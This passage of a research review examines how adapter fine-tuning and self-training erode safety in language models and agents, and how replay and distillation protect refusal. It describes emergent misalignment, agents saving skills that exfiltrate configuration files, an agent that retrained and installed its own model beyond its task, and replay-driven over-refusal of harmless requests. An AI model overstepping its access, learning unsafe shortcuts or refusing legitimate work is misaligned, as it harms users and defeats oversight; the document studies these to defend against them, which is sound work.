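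Tests of bias often use BBQ. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which a boy and a girl stay after class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at mathematics. Nothing in the story answers it, so a model that regularly picks the girl is relying on a stereotype. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) found that changes in bias scores after fine-tuning accompanied shifts in the models' internal activations, including when the fine-tuning used adapters. Bias can therefore be measured from those activations, but this does not establish that a typical harmless adapter makes bias worse.

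There is even less evidence from chains of adapters. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure truthfulness or bias, and Guo and colleagues report both only as parts of their combined safety score. Bach and colleagues report TruthfulQA separately, but a score after training cannot show a change without an earlier score for comparison. Ung and colleagues found a large drop in BBQ accuracy, but in a model without safety training. Separate bias scores are not hard to obtain. For example, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) runs three bias benchmarks on every model it trains.

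### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on one narrow kind of bad example. Betley, Warncke and colleagues described it in 2025 after training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. According to the summary in Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, and the later GPT-4.1 did so for about 50%. These answers included hostility towards humans and malicious advice.

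*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that training on the same insecure code had little effect when the examples presented it as teaching material. The effect is also much weaker in many open models. In a later test on nine of them, 0.68% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.07% before.

Even a small adapter can cause emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that Turner and colleagues produced it with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix, which amounts to 8,192 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. With various adapters and harmful datasets, Turner and colleagues also made 14-billion-parameter models give up to 40% misaligned answers while remaining 99% coherent.

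All of these results come from training on harmful data, so they show what an adapter can do but not what a harmless one usually does. The matching controls, which used harmless data, are reassuring. When Drake and Eberstadt trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-32B, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 0.1% after training on secure code. Wang and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in GPT-4o after training it on correct advice. When they mixed correct and incorrect examples, their tests detected misalignment only once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

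There are exceptions. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, and after five to ten steps it became mildly incoherent and mildly misaligned. A company's own records may also contain errors. If a quarter of the billing examples overcharged customers, an adapter trained on them would no longer count as harmless.

### Does a higher rank make it worse?

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) found that misalignment rose with the adapter's rank. They trained Gemma3-4B, a small model that accepts images, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers, then tested it on unrelated pictures and text prompts. A judging model scored each answer from 0 (aligned) to 100 (misaligned). They took the worst score from three answers to each prompt and averaged these across prompts.

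With the rank-128 adapter, the model's severity score was 70.7 on the picture questions and 41.2 on text. With the rank-8 adapter, it was 39.1 on pictures and only 1.2 on text, so a company that tested only in text would have passed that adapter. The original model scored 1.4 on pictures. These scores measure severity, not the percentage of bad answers. The results come from one model and one round of training, and Gulati and Raval did not test whether several rounds make the harm worse.

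They also report that training on 10% harmful data gave a score of 39.12, with a margin of 1.51. They give exactly the same figures for rank 8 with entirely harmful data, so one of the two results may be a copying error. Because they used the same learning rate at every rank, the larger adapters may simply have learned the racist answers more thoroughly.

Drake and Eberstadt found the opposite trend with insecure code. In Qwen2.5-32B, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning produced almost no misaligned answers. They did only one run at each rank, and the 7B and 14B versions stayed at about 2% or below at every rank.

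Their explanation is that a very small adapter has no room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. Instead, it strengthens a general tendency to misbehave that the model picked up in pre-training, which also makes insecure code more likely. A larger adapter can learn the narrow skill alone. This could explain the disagreement, since the racist answers were openly harmful and contained no harmless-looking skill to learn separately. In Drake and Eberstadt's work, full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned. Choosing a particular rank is therefore not a reliable way to make an adapter safe.

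### Ordinary datasets carry opinions

Value drift is a change in the positions a model takes on contested questions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured it with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and the drift for each position is

drift = average probability after training − average probability before training

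Researchers fully fine-tuned pre-trained Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on two common instruction datasets, neither of which was created to teach opinions. After training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the smallest Llama's neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 points, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca instead raised its supportive answers by 15 points. These shifts match the datasets' own examples on topics related to the test, of which 72% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

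Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. They report that this changed values little or not at all, but their figures are less clear. One of the three methods raised support for immigration by 18 points, more than training on Alpaca had, and support for climate action by 27.

Adapters for new skills usually learn from example answers, as these models did in the first stage, so they could pick up opinions the same way. But a billing dataset contains few opinions, and a released model already has positions from earlier training, unlike a model that has only been pre-trained. The experiment doesn't show how far a small adapter would shift those positions.

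### Can internal measures give an early warning?

Researchers can find a direction v for a character trait in the same way as the refusal direction, by comparing answers that show the trait with answers that do not. The change that training causes in the trait is then

shift = (h_after − h_before) · v̂

where h is the model's average activation on a fixed set of texts and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose method Drake and Eberstadt describe, also use such directions to screen training examples before any training takes place.

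Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into millions of simpler features. One feature, which responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, separated all their misaligned versions of GPT-4o from the aligned ones. It was noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, though the behavioural test still found no misaligned answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Strengthening a single one could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that even activations from before the narrow training could be used to predict which test questions would later get worse answers.

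These measures have two weaknesses for a company that keeps adding adapters. The first is that the result depends on which texts are used to take the measurement. On one set of texts, Drake and Eberstadt's adapters had moved the released model towards the misaligned direction, and on another, slightly away from it. Only the ranking of the training methods was the same on both sets.

The other weakness is that traits can change separately, so one warning feature cannot cover them all. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that agreeing with users, flattering them and telling the truth have separate directions. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), training models to agree with users raised other kinds of misalignment by less than 5 points. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended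 Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, but lowered honesty on a separate test only from 56.3% to 46.2%.

### Are values more robust than refusal?

One argument is that a small weight change should disturb truthfulness and fairness less than refusal. Refusal depends heavily on a few opening words, while truthfulness and fairness affect whole answers and draw on patterns from all of pre-training. Two findings fit this view. The cold-style models stayed about as accurate as the originals, and about 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring Wang and colleagues' misaligned GPT-4o down to 0.1% misaligned answers.

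No published experiment seems to have tested whether values are more spread out than refusal, and some evidence suggests they are not. If a single feature can make most of a model's answers misaligned, at least some broad behaviour can be controlled through very few features, as refusal can. Drake and Eberstadt cut one model's misaligned answers from 21% to 10% by removing one direction. Gulati and Raval found that ten components capture 60% to 70% of the variation in their misaligned model's activations. This is weaker evidence, because they did not analyse how the activations had changed from the original model's, and ordinary activations may be just as concentrated.

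The main argument that values are more fragile is that changes in them are harder to detect. A refusal test has a clear right answer for each request, so companies can run it after every update. Honesty, flattery, bias and care with tools each need their own test, and the right answer often depends on the situation. The warm models kept their refusals and, with one exception, their scores on general knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those checks would have released them. In a sequential stack, it would then train the next adapter on a model that was already less truthful.

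## What changes when the agent produces its own training data?

In the experiments so far, people chose the training examples, so a company could at least read them before training. That check disappears when an agent learns from its own work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that every self-trained model tested became less safe, even when the data it generated contained nothing openly harmful.

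The loop has four steps. The agent acts, it receives feedback, software turns the record into training data, and training updates the model. In symbols,

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

where θ is the agent, τ is the record of what it did, r is the feedback and f is the update rule. The updated agent then produces the next record, so an error in one round can shape the data for the next.

Suppose the telephone company trains a new adapter each month on the conversations that customers rated highest. Out of 10,000 conversations, 50 are attempts at account theft. The agent refuses 45 of them and falls for 5. The 45 thieves it refused give the lowest rating and the other 5 give the highest. Although the agent refused 90% of the attempts, the filtered training set contains five examples of helping a thief and none of refusing one.

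These numbers are invented, but the bias they illustrate seems to be real. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that experience from harmless tasks alone can make an agent less safe in risky situations. They attribute this to the experience being mostly about carrying out tasks.

### Models that train on their own tasks

Shao and colleagues compared released models from three self-training methods with the models they started from. In Absolute-Zero, one model writes and solves coding puzzles, and a program checks the answers by running the code. AgentGen uses language models to create environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on records of those tasks. SEAgent operates a computer by looking at the screen, while a second program gives it harder exercises as it improves. In all three, software writes the tasks, so the model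 can learn from examples that no person has read.

The table shows the results for Absolute-Zero before and after self-training. The first three columns give the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a judging model rated safe. The last column gives the percentage of requests for malicious code that the tested model refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code refused |
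|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Safety fell in all 14 comparisons. Some of the falls on HarmBench are small enough to be chance, but the falls of 6 to 9 points on SALAD-Bench are not, because it has more than 21,000 requests. The most striking change was in how often the smaller coding model refused requests for malicious code, which fell from 50 of 160 before self-training to one afterwards.

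These figures are weaker evidence about released agents than they seem, because the first two models in the table had only been pre-trained and so had little safety training to lose. AgentGen is a better test in this respect, and it also became less safe, although it started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a finished model with safety training.

SEAgent also started from a finished model, with 7 billion parameters. After self-training, the share of 140 risky computer tasks that it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. When a user asked for a horrific picture to be put in an ordinary video to frighten people on social media, the original agent refused, but the self-trained one opened the editing software and started work. Unsafe completions on tasks involving phishing websites rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. This comparison is rough because the two versions cannot have been scored on the same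 number of phishing cases. The first percentage fits 2 cases out of 11, and the second fits 5 out of 7 or 10 out of 14.

Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero themselves for 200 steps on the two 7-billion-parameter models and tested safety every ten steps. Safety declined over the whole run, and they conclude that each step reduces it further. In supervised training on database queries, by contrast, Qi, Panda and colleagues found that most of the damage occurred in the first ten steps. However, a single HarmBench score has a margin of error of about five points, about as large as the whole decline in the released versions of these models. The trend is therefore good evidence that safety fell, but weaker evidence that it fell evenly.

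None of these results isolates the effect of adapters. Shao and colleagues compared models before and after self-training but did not separate updates to all the weights from updates through an adapter. They also tested only one course of self-training per model, not a stack.

### Notes and skills can weaken refusal too

An agent can become less safe even when its weights stay fixed. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies that had worked. With these notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, compared with 99.4% before. The share of these requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as reference only, and to decide for itself, raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

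The notes may have weakened refusal because they made the prompt long and focused on completing software tasks, rather than because of their specific advice. Before learning, the agent's instructions were a single sentence. Afterwards they included pages of coding advice and an invitation to use it. A control with equally long but unrelated notes would settle this.

A simulated customer-service agent was closer to the telephone company's situation. It stored its past actions and customers' ratings of them, and the researchers tested it every ten rounds. It behaved well until about round 60, then changed abruptly. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. Each test had only ten questions, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

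*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of drift in more detail. Models chose between solving mathematics problems by writing code, which lost them 0.7 points, and reasoning without code, which lost them 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Writing code therefore gives a higher expected score only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or more than 10 percentage points on a hard one. Each model first solved up to five easy problems, with its record and rewards kept in the prompt, and was then given a hard one.

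The researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also trained two versions of the Qwen model to use code when appropriate, each with a rank-16 adapter. One version learned from pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and the other from rewards for its own answers (GRPO). The table compares percentage results on 157 hard problems when the models saw no easy problems beforehand and when they saw five.

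| Model | Used code | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 → 47.1 | 32.5 → 25.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 → 24.8 | 54.8 → 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2 → 28.7 | 62.4 → 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3 → 17.2 | 59.2 → 45.2 |

Five easy successes in the prompt, with no change to the weights, were enough to cancel what the agent had learned through the adapters. Han and colleagues add that the specially trained versions ended up worse than the original, but the differences in accuracy (1.3 and 5.1 points) are small enough to be due to chance.

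In a second experiment, eight copies of an 8-billion-parameter model played a game in which each could collude or abstain, and collusion succeeded only if enough of them joined. When four were needed, the untrained copies colluded 76.8% of the time. Training against collusion lowered this to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO. Over three rounds, collusion then rose again when two or four colluders were enough, but faded when six or eight were needed. The behaviour is milder than the word "collusion" suggests. In the printed example prompt, the choice is whether to invest in a shared pool or keep one's money, and a successful investment makes everybody richer. The game shows that visible success can override a trained preference, but it does not show that the agents became willing to do harm.

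A third experiment, on group bargaining, did not follow the general pattern. Agents trained with DPO to stick to their assigned side kept doing so over six rounds, while untrained agents increasingly gave way. The effects of training before release can therefore last in some settings, even as agents gain experience.

### Unsafe successes that become reusable skills

Many agents now save successful procedures as skills, usually text files, and load them for similar tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this causes harm. A user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local configuration files, which often hold passwords, to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. Many tasks later, somebody asks for the standard scripts in a new project. The agent follows the saved skill and leaks that person's files too, although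 the second request was innocent.

The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-learning method, all running on the same language model. Each agent worked through nine malicious and nine related harmless tasks, then three new harmless ones. They wiped everything except the skill library between tasks, so any lasting harm had to come through it. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 loaded them in the final three tasks, and 15 did harm in those tasks. Averaged over all combinations, the agents did harm in 13.1% of the final tasks.

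When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, this average fell to 1.5%. Mao and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from malicious experience. But in a separate test of two combinations, the average was 16.0% without any malicious tasks, and it rose to 35.3% after three malicious tasks and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% and 1.5% figures are consistent only if these two combinations caused nearly all the harm in the harmless-only test. It is therefore unclear how much risk comes from ordinary experience, and the amount may depend heavily on the agent and the method.

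Mao and colleagues also built a safeguard, SafeEvolve, which deletes unsafe steps when the agent writes a skill and ranks risky skills lower when the agent searches for one. On one agent, SafeEvolve cut harm in the final tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also cut task completion from 53.3% to 40.7%. A milder version reached 5.3% harm and 52.0% completion. Much of the benefit may come from better management of skills in general, because a version that judged skills only by their usefulness cut harm to 8.0% and raised completion to 72.0%.

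A skill library can also lose good procedures. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, 2026) gave an agent a library of limited size and moved the agent from geometry to number theory. New skills gradually displaced geometry skills that had worked. The experiment measured ability rather than safety, but a procedure for checking a customer's identity could disappear in the same way.

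Skills matter for adapters because an adapter can learn the behaviour a skill describes. If the company has trained an adapter on successful conversations in which the agent followed an unsafe skill, deleting the skill file no longer removes the behaviour.

### An agent that decided to retrain its own model

A company may also create a self-training loop without planning to. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes an experiment with two copies of the same open model. One copy ran an application that translated plain requests into an invented database language. The other worked as a coding agent, and the researchers asked it to fix the application's wrong answers.

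The application had scored 0% on test questions because the model had never seen the language. The agent worked out that the model was the cause, trained it further and installed the new version. The application and all future copies of the agent then ran on that version. Nobody had told the agent to train or replace anything, although it had access to the weights, the training tools and a way to install a new model.

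Access to weights and training tools made agents more likely to propose retraining, while a clear way to fix the application's own code made them less likely to. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole process.

In further demonstrations, Irregular showed that such retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned, and that the new model could memorise sensitive information and repeat it later. Both changes spread to every service that used the model. If the telephone company let its agent maintain the billing software and the same model answered customers, a routine repair could change how the company responds to account thieves, and a safety team that tests only planned updates would not know to test the model again.

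Retraining may not be the only way an agent's weights can change, since *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that models can edit their own.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

There is a serious argument that self-training should disrupt what a model has already learned less than the supervised training in earlier sections does. In supervised training, a model imitates answers it is given, whereas in reinforcement learning it writes its own answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely. Two studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning does less damage to earlier abilities than supervised training.

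Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. Reinforcement learning matched or nearly matched supervised training on the new task, and the models lost hardly any performance on other tasks. With supervised training, the models either lost a great deal of performance on other tasks or, at a lower learning rate, improved less on the new one.

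Their explanation starts from two ways of measuring the distance between the model's answers, π, and the ideal answers for the new task, π*:

supervised training: minimise Σ π*(y) log [π*(y) / π(y)]

reinforcement learning: minimise Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π*(y)]

The sums run over all possible answers y. The first weights each answer by its probability under the ideal distribution, so the model has to make every ideal answer likely, even those it would never have written, by taking probability from other answers. The second weights each answer by the model's own probability of giving it, so the model can shift towards good answers it already gives occasionally and leave the rest alone.

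In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the reinforcement-learning measure caused less forgetting than the supervised measure only when the model had a separate part for old knowledge. They first represented the model as a single bell curve that had to move from old knowledge to a new task. The reinforcement-learning measure then caused slightly more forgetting (a loss of 0.70, against 0.64 for the supervised measure, on a scale from 0 to 1). With two curves, one for old knowledge and one free to move, it left the old curve almost intact, while the supervised measure caused a loss of 0.12. A language model has many separate abilities, so the second case is probably closer to reality.

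The answers also have to be regenerated during training. When Chen and colleagues collected correct answers from the original model once and then trained it on them, the model forgot much more than it did with reinforcement learning. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented much of this forgetting. The telephone company's monthly adapter would not benefit, because it learns from a fixed set of old conversations.

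Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) similarly found in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task move from the original model's, and that reinforcement learning tends to find the solution that moves them least.

It is unclear whether this protection extends to refusal. Shenfeld and colleagues write about knowledge and capabilities. Chen and colleagues include two safety datasets among the tasks a model should retain, but their headline figure averages them with three tests of skill. A model that lost 10 points on both safety datasets and gained 7 on each of the others would show no forgetting by that measure. The low average forgetting they report is encouraging, but it does not establish that refusal survived.

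Absolute-Zero is evidence that safety behaviour may not survive when an agent produces its own training data. Its models wrote their own puzzles and learned from their fresh answers by reinforcement learning, but they still became less safe on every test. Shao and colleagues did not compare this with supervised training on the same puzzles, which might have reduced safety even more.

The theory also covers only behaviour that the reward does not affect. In Chen and colleagues' method, the model writes several answers to each request, and training makes those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose an account thief's request produces seven refusals and one helpful answer, and the reward is 1 for a satisfied customer and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.125, so training makes the helpful answer more likely and all seven refusals less likely. Fresh data does not help, because training on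 this reward makes the agent refuse less.

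## Can rehearsing safe behaviour during training preserve it?

Rehearsal can preserve refusal through at least three adapters, but it can also make a model refuse far too many harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed the same 500 examples of safe behaviour into the training data of each adapter. Mistral-7B then carried out 1.0% of harmful requests, compared with 52.1% before any adapter training. It also refused 66.4% of harmless requests that look suspicious, up from 13.0%.

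Researchers call this method replay. Two related protections are elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, and logit distillation, which trains the model to match its original output scores on stored prompts. A company could add any of the three to a self-training loop, where the agent trains on its own data, which may contain no refusals.

### How the three protections work

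Training an adapter normally minimises a task loss, L_task, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the answers in training data such as the billing examples. Each protection adds another term to this loss.

**Elastic weight consolidation.** Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed the loss

L = L_task + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

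Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value in the model worth preserving, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. Fᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much the old behaviour depends on that weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more.

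"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" describes a network trained on ten Atari games in turn. The network learned to play several games when training penalized changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier games, but never more than one at a time without that penalty. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, penalizing changes to every weight equally protected the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second.

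One weakness is that the penalty treats each weight separately. Suppose safe answers depend only on the sum of two weights. Raising both by 1 does damage, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 does none, but both changes get the same penalty. This matters for refusal because the few sensitive directions that Springer and colleagues found can each combine many weights.

Importance values computed during early tasks may also become unreliable later in a long chain, as *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) suggests. *Act on What You See* (2026) still applies the method to the shared adapter weights of a robot-navigation model between two stages of training.

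**Replay.** The company keeps a store of prompts with good answers, including refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. It trains on them alongside the new task:

L = L_task + β L_store

L_store is the ordinary prediction loss on the stored answers, and β sets its weight.

**Logit distillation.** Logits are the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The store now holds the original model's logits, z⁰, and training penalises any departure from them:

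L = L_task + α · average of (z − z⁰)²

Buzzega and colleagues introduced this method for image classifiers and called it Dark Experience Replay. They compared logits because converting them into probabilities loses information. They also proposed combining it with ordinary replay by adding both terms to the task loss.

Unlike distillation, replaying refusals can push a model's refusal rate above its original level. Suppose the original model refuses a stored request 60% of the time, and training on billing disputes lowers this to 40%. Distillation pushes the rate back towards 60%, where its loss is zero. Replaying a refusal has a loss of −log p, where p is the probability of refusing. This loss is still 0.51 at 60%, so training keeps pushing the rate towards 100%.

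### Protecting a model through one new task

*Unforgotten Safety* compares these methods on three harmless tasks: school mathematics, judging whether film reviews are positive, and writing Python code. The researchers first safety-trained a pre-trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. They then trained a rank-8 adapter for one of the tasks. The store for distillation held only harmful prompts and was 5% the size of the task data.

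Each cell in the table gives the harmful-compliance rate, followed by the score on the new task, both in percent.

| Method | Mathematics | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
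| Logit distillation | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

Elastic weight consolidation was the least effective protection. It left most of the damage from mathematics training in place, and on code it more than halved the model's score. Learning without Forgetting needs no stored safety examples because it keeps the model's internal activations on the new task's prompts close to the safe model's. A-GEM checks each training step against stored safety examples and removes the part of the step that would make the model worse on them.

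The paper concludes that logit distillation gave the best balance, although A-GEM did about as well on harmless data. When the researchers replaced 10% of the task data with harmful requests and answers, harmful compliance ranged from 1.7% to 5.9% with distillation, from 6.8% to 16.6% with A-GEM, and from 77% to 87% without protection. With 30% harmful data in the mathematics set, the rate with distillation was still only 4.8%.

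Learning without Forgetting failed that test, with harmful-compliance rates of 55.6% at 20% harmful data and 59.9% at 30%. Its results at 10% are hard to judge because *Unforgotten Safety* lists identical rates for this method with and without the harmful data on all three tasks, so one set may be a copying error.

Distillation also worked on two other model families. After mathematics training with 10% harmful data, it held harmful compliance to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and 4.0% on Gemma-2B, compared with 83.7% and 78.8% without protection. A small store of examples worked nearly as well as a large one. On Llama-2, harmful compliance was 3.5% with 50 stored examples and 2.3% with 250.

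The protected models refused more harmless requests. Averaged over three test sets, Llama-2's over-refusal rate was 9% to 16% with distillation and about 1% without protection. The comparison doesn't include the safety-trained model before it learned the new task, so distillation may have preserved existing over-refusal instead of creating it.

The study's results show that distillation can protect refusal through a single adapter, even one trained on partly harmful data. The study covers only one new task, so the results do not extend to a stack of adapters.

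### Protecting a model through three adapters

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested replay and distillation in the chains of code, German and science adapters described earlier. They stored 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers, keeping only prompts that the original model handled correctly. They added the same 500 examples to the 5,000 task examples for every adapter, making up about 9% of the data.

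The table shows percentages after the third adapter, averaged over three of the six task orders. The OR-Bench and XSTest requests are all harmless.

| Model and training | Harmful requests carried out | OR-Bench requests refused | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 |
| No protection | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 |
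| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
| No protection | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Replay | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Distillation | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
| Both | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

Replay trains a model on stored answers, so it can make the model refuse more often than the original did. Distillation preserves the original model's behaviour, including its faults. With distillation, Mistral still carried out nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused about three quarters of the harmless requests in OR-Bench. Distillation also prevented an improvement in Llama, because unprotected training had removed most of its over-refusal.

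This explains an apparent conflict between the two studies. In *Unforgotten Safety*, models complied with fewer harmful requests after distillation than after training with safety examples mixed into the data, the form of replay that *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) recommends. But the original model in *Unforgotten Safety* had just learned to refuse the kind of prompts in the store, so its scores were worth copying, while Mistral-7B, as released, was a much worse model to copy.

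Replay did not make Mistral better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. After replay, it refused 99% of the harmful OR-Bench requests, but its refusal rate for harmless ones had risen even more, so the gap between the two rates shrank from 59 percentage points in the original model to 33. With distillation, the gap was 52 points. On Llama, the gap was about 23 points under all three forms of protection, close to the original model's 25 and far below the 53 after unprotected training.

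Adding distillation to replay worked better on Llama than on Mistral. On Llama, it cut XSTest refusals from 24.9% to 10.5% while harmful compliance stayed about the same. On Mistral, it also reduced over-refusal, but harmful compliance rose from 1.0% to 7.1%. A company therefore has more reason to use both methods if its original model is well behaved.

The combination also made harmful compliance much less dependent on task order. Across all six orders, the final rate ranged from 6.2% to 8.8% on Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% on Llama. Without protection, it varied by 18 points on Mistral and 32 points on Llama. Gemma-2-9B, tested on a single order, showed the same contrast between replay and distillation. Replay lowered its harmful compliance from 2.1% to 1.2% but raised its OR-Bench refusals from 79.0% to 91.6%. Distillation left harmful compliance at 2.1% and raised refusals to 82.4%.

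None of this was visible in the task scores. Mistral's final code-completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under every training method. With replay, distillation or both, the models also forgot slightly less of their earlier tasks than they did without protection. If the telephone company checked only how well its agent handled billing disputes and wrote scripts, it would not notice that the agent had started turning away honest customers.

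### What should the store contain?

More harmless examples in the store reduce over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated two of the Mistral runs, using both signals, with 250 harmful and 250 harmless examples. OR-Bench refusals fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other. Harmful compliance rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, but neither rise is clearly larger than chance could explain. The model still refused about half of the harmless requests, compared with 13.0% originally.

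The style of the examples may explain part of this. The harmful prompts in the store were plainly worded, while the harmless ones imitated the elaborate wording of attempts to trick a model. A model could reduce its loss on both kinds by refusing plain questions that mention something dangerous, and most XSTest prompts are questions like that. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test this.

Pairing the examples more closely seems to help. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters for Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Training on refusals alone raised the refusal rate for manipulation requests from 9.5% to 84.8%, but also raised the refusal rate on XSTest from 2% to 74%.

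They then turned harmful prompts into pairs of prompts on the same topic, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. Adding such pairs to the training data reduced refusals of the harmless prompts in new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful prompts fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. For the telephone company, a pair might be a request to get into a stranger's account and one to get back into the customer's own.

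The source of the helpful answers also matters. López-Ávila and colleagues found that XSTest refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when they replaced helpful answers from other sources with the model's own. They also used a different loss for each type of prompt. The model trained directly on refusals for harmful prompts, and learned to match the original model's output probabilities on harmless ones. This could suit a model like Mistral, which answers most harmless requests well but refuses too few harmful ones. It would suit Llama-3 less, because its original behaviour on harmless requests that look suspicious is what needs correcting.

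Distillation may not preserve safety behaviour if it uses only harmless tasks. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that models distilled this way became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### What changes in a longer chain?

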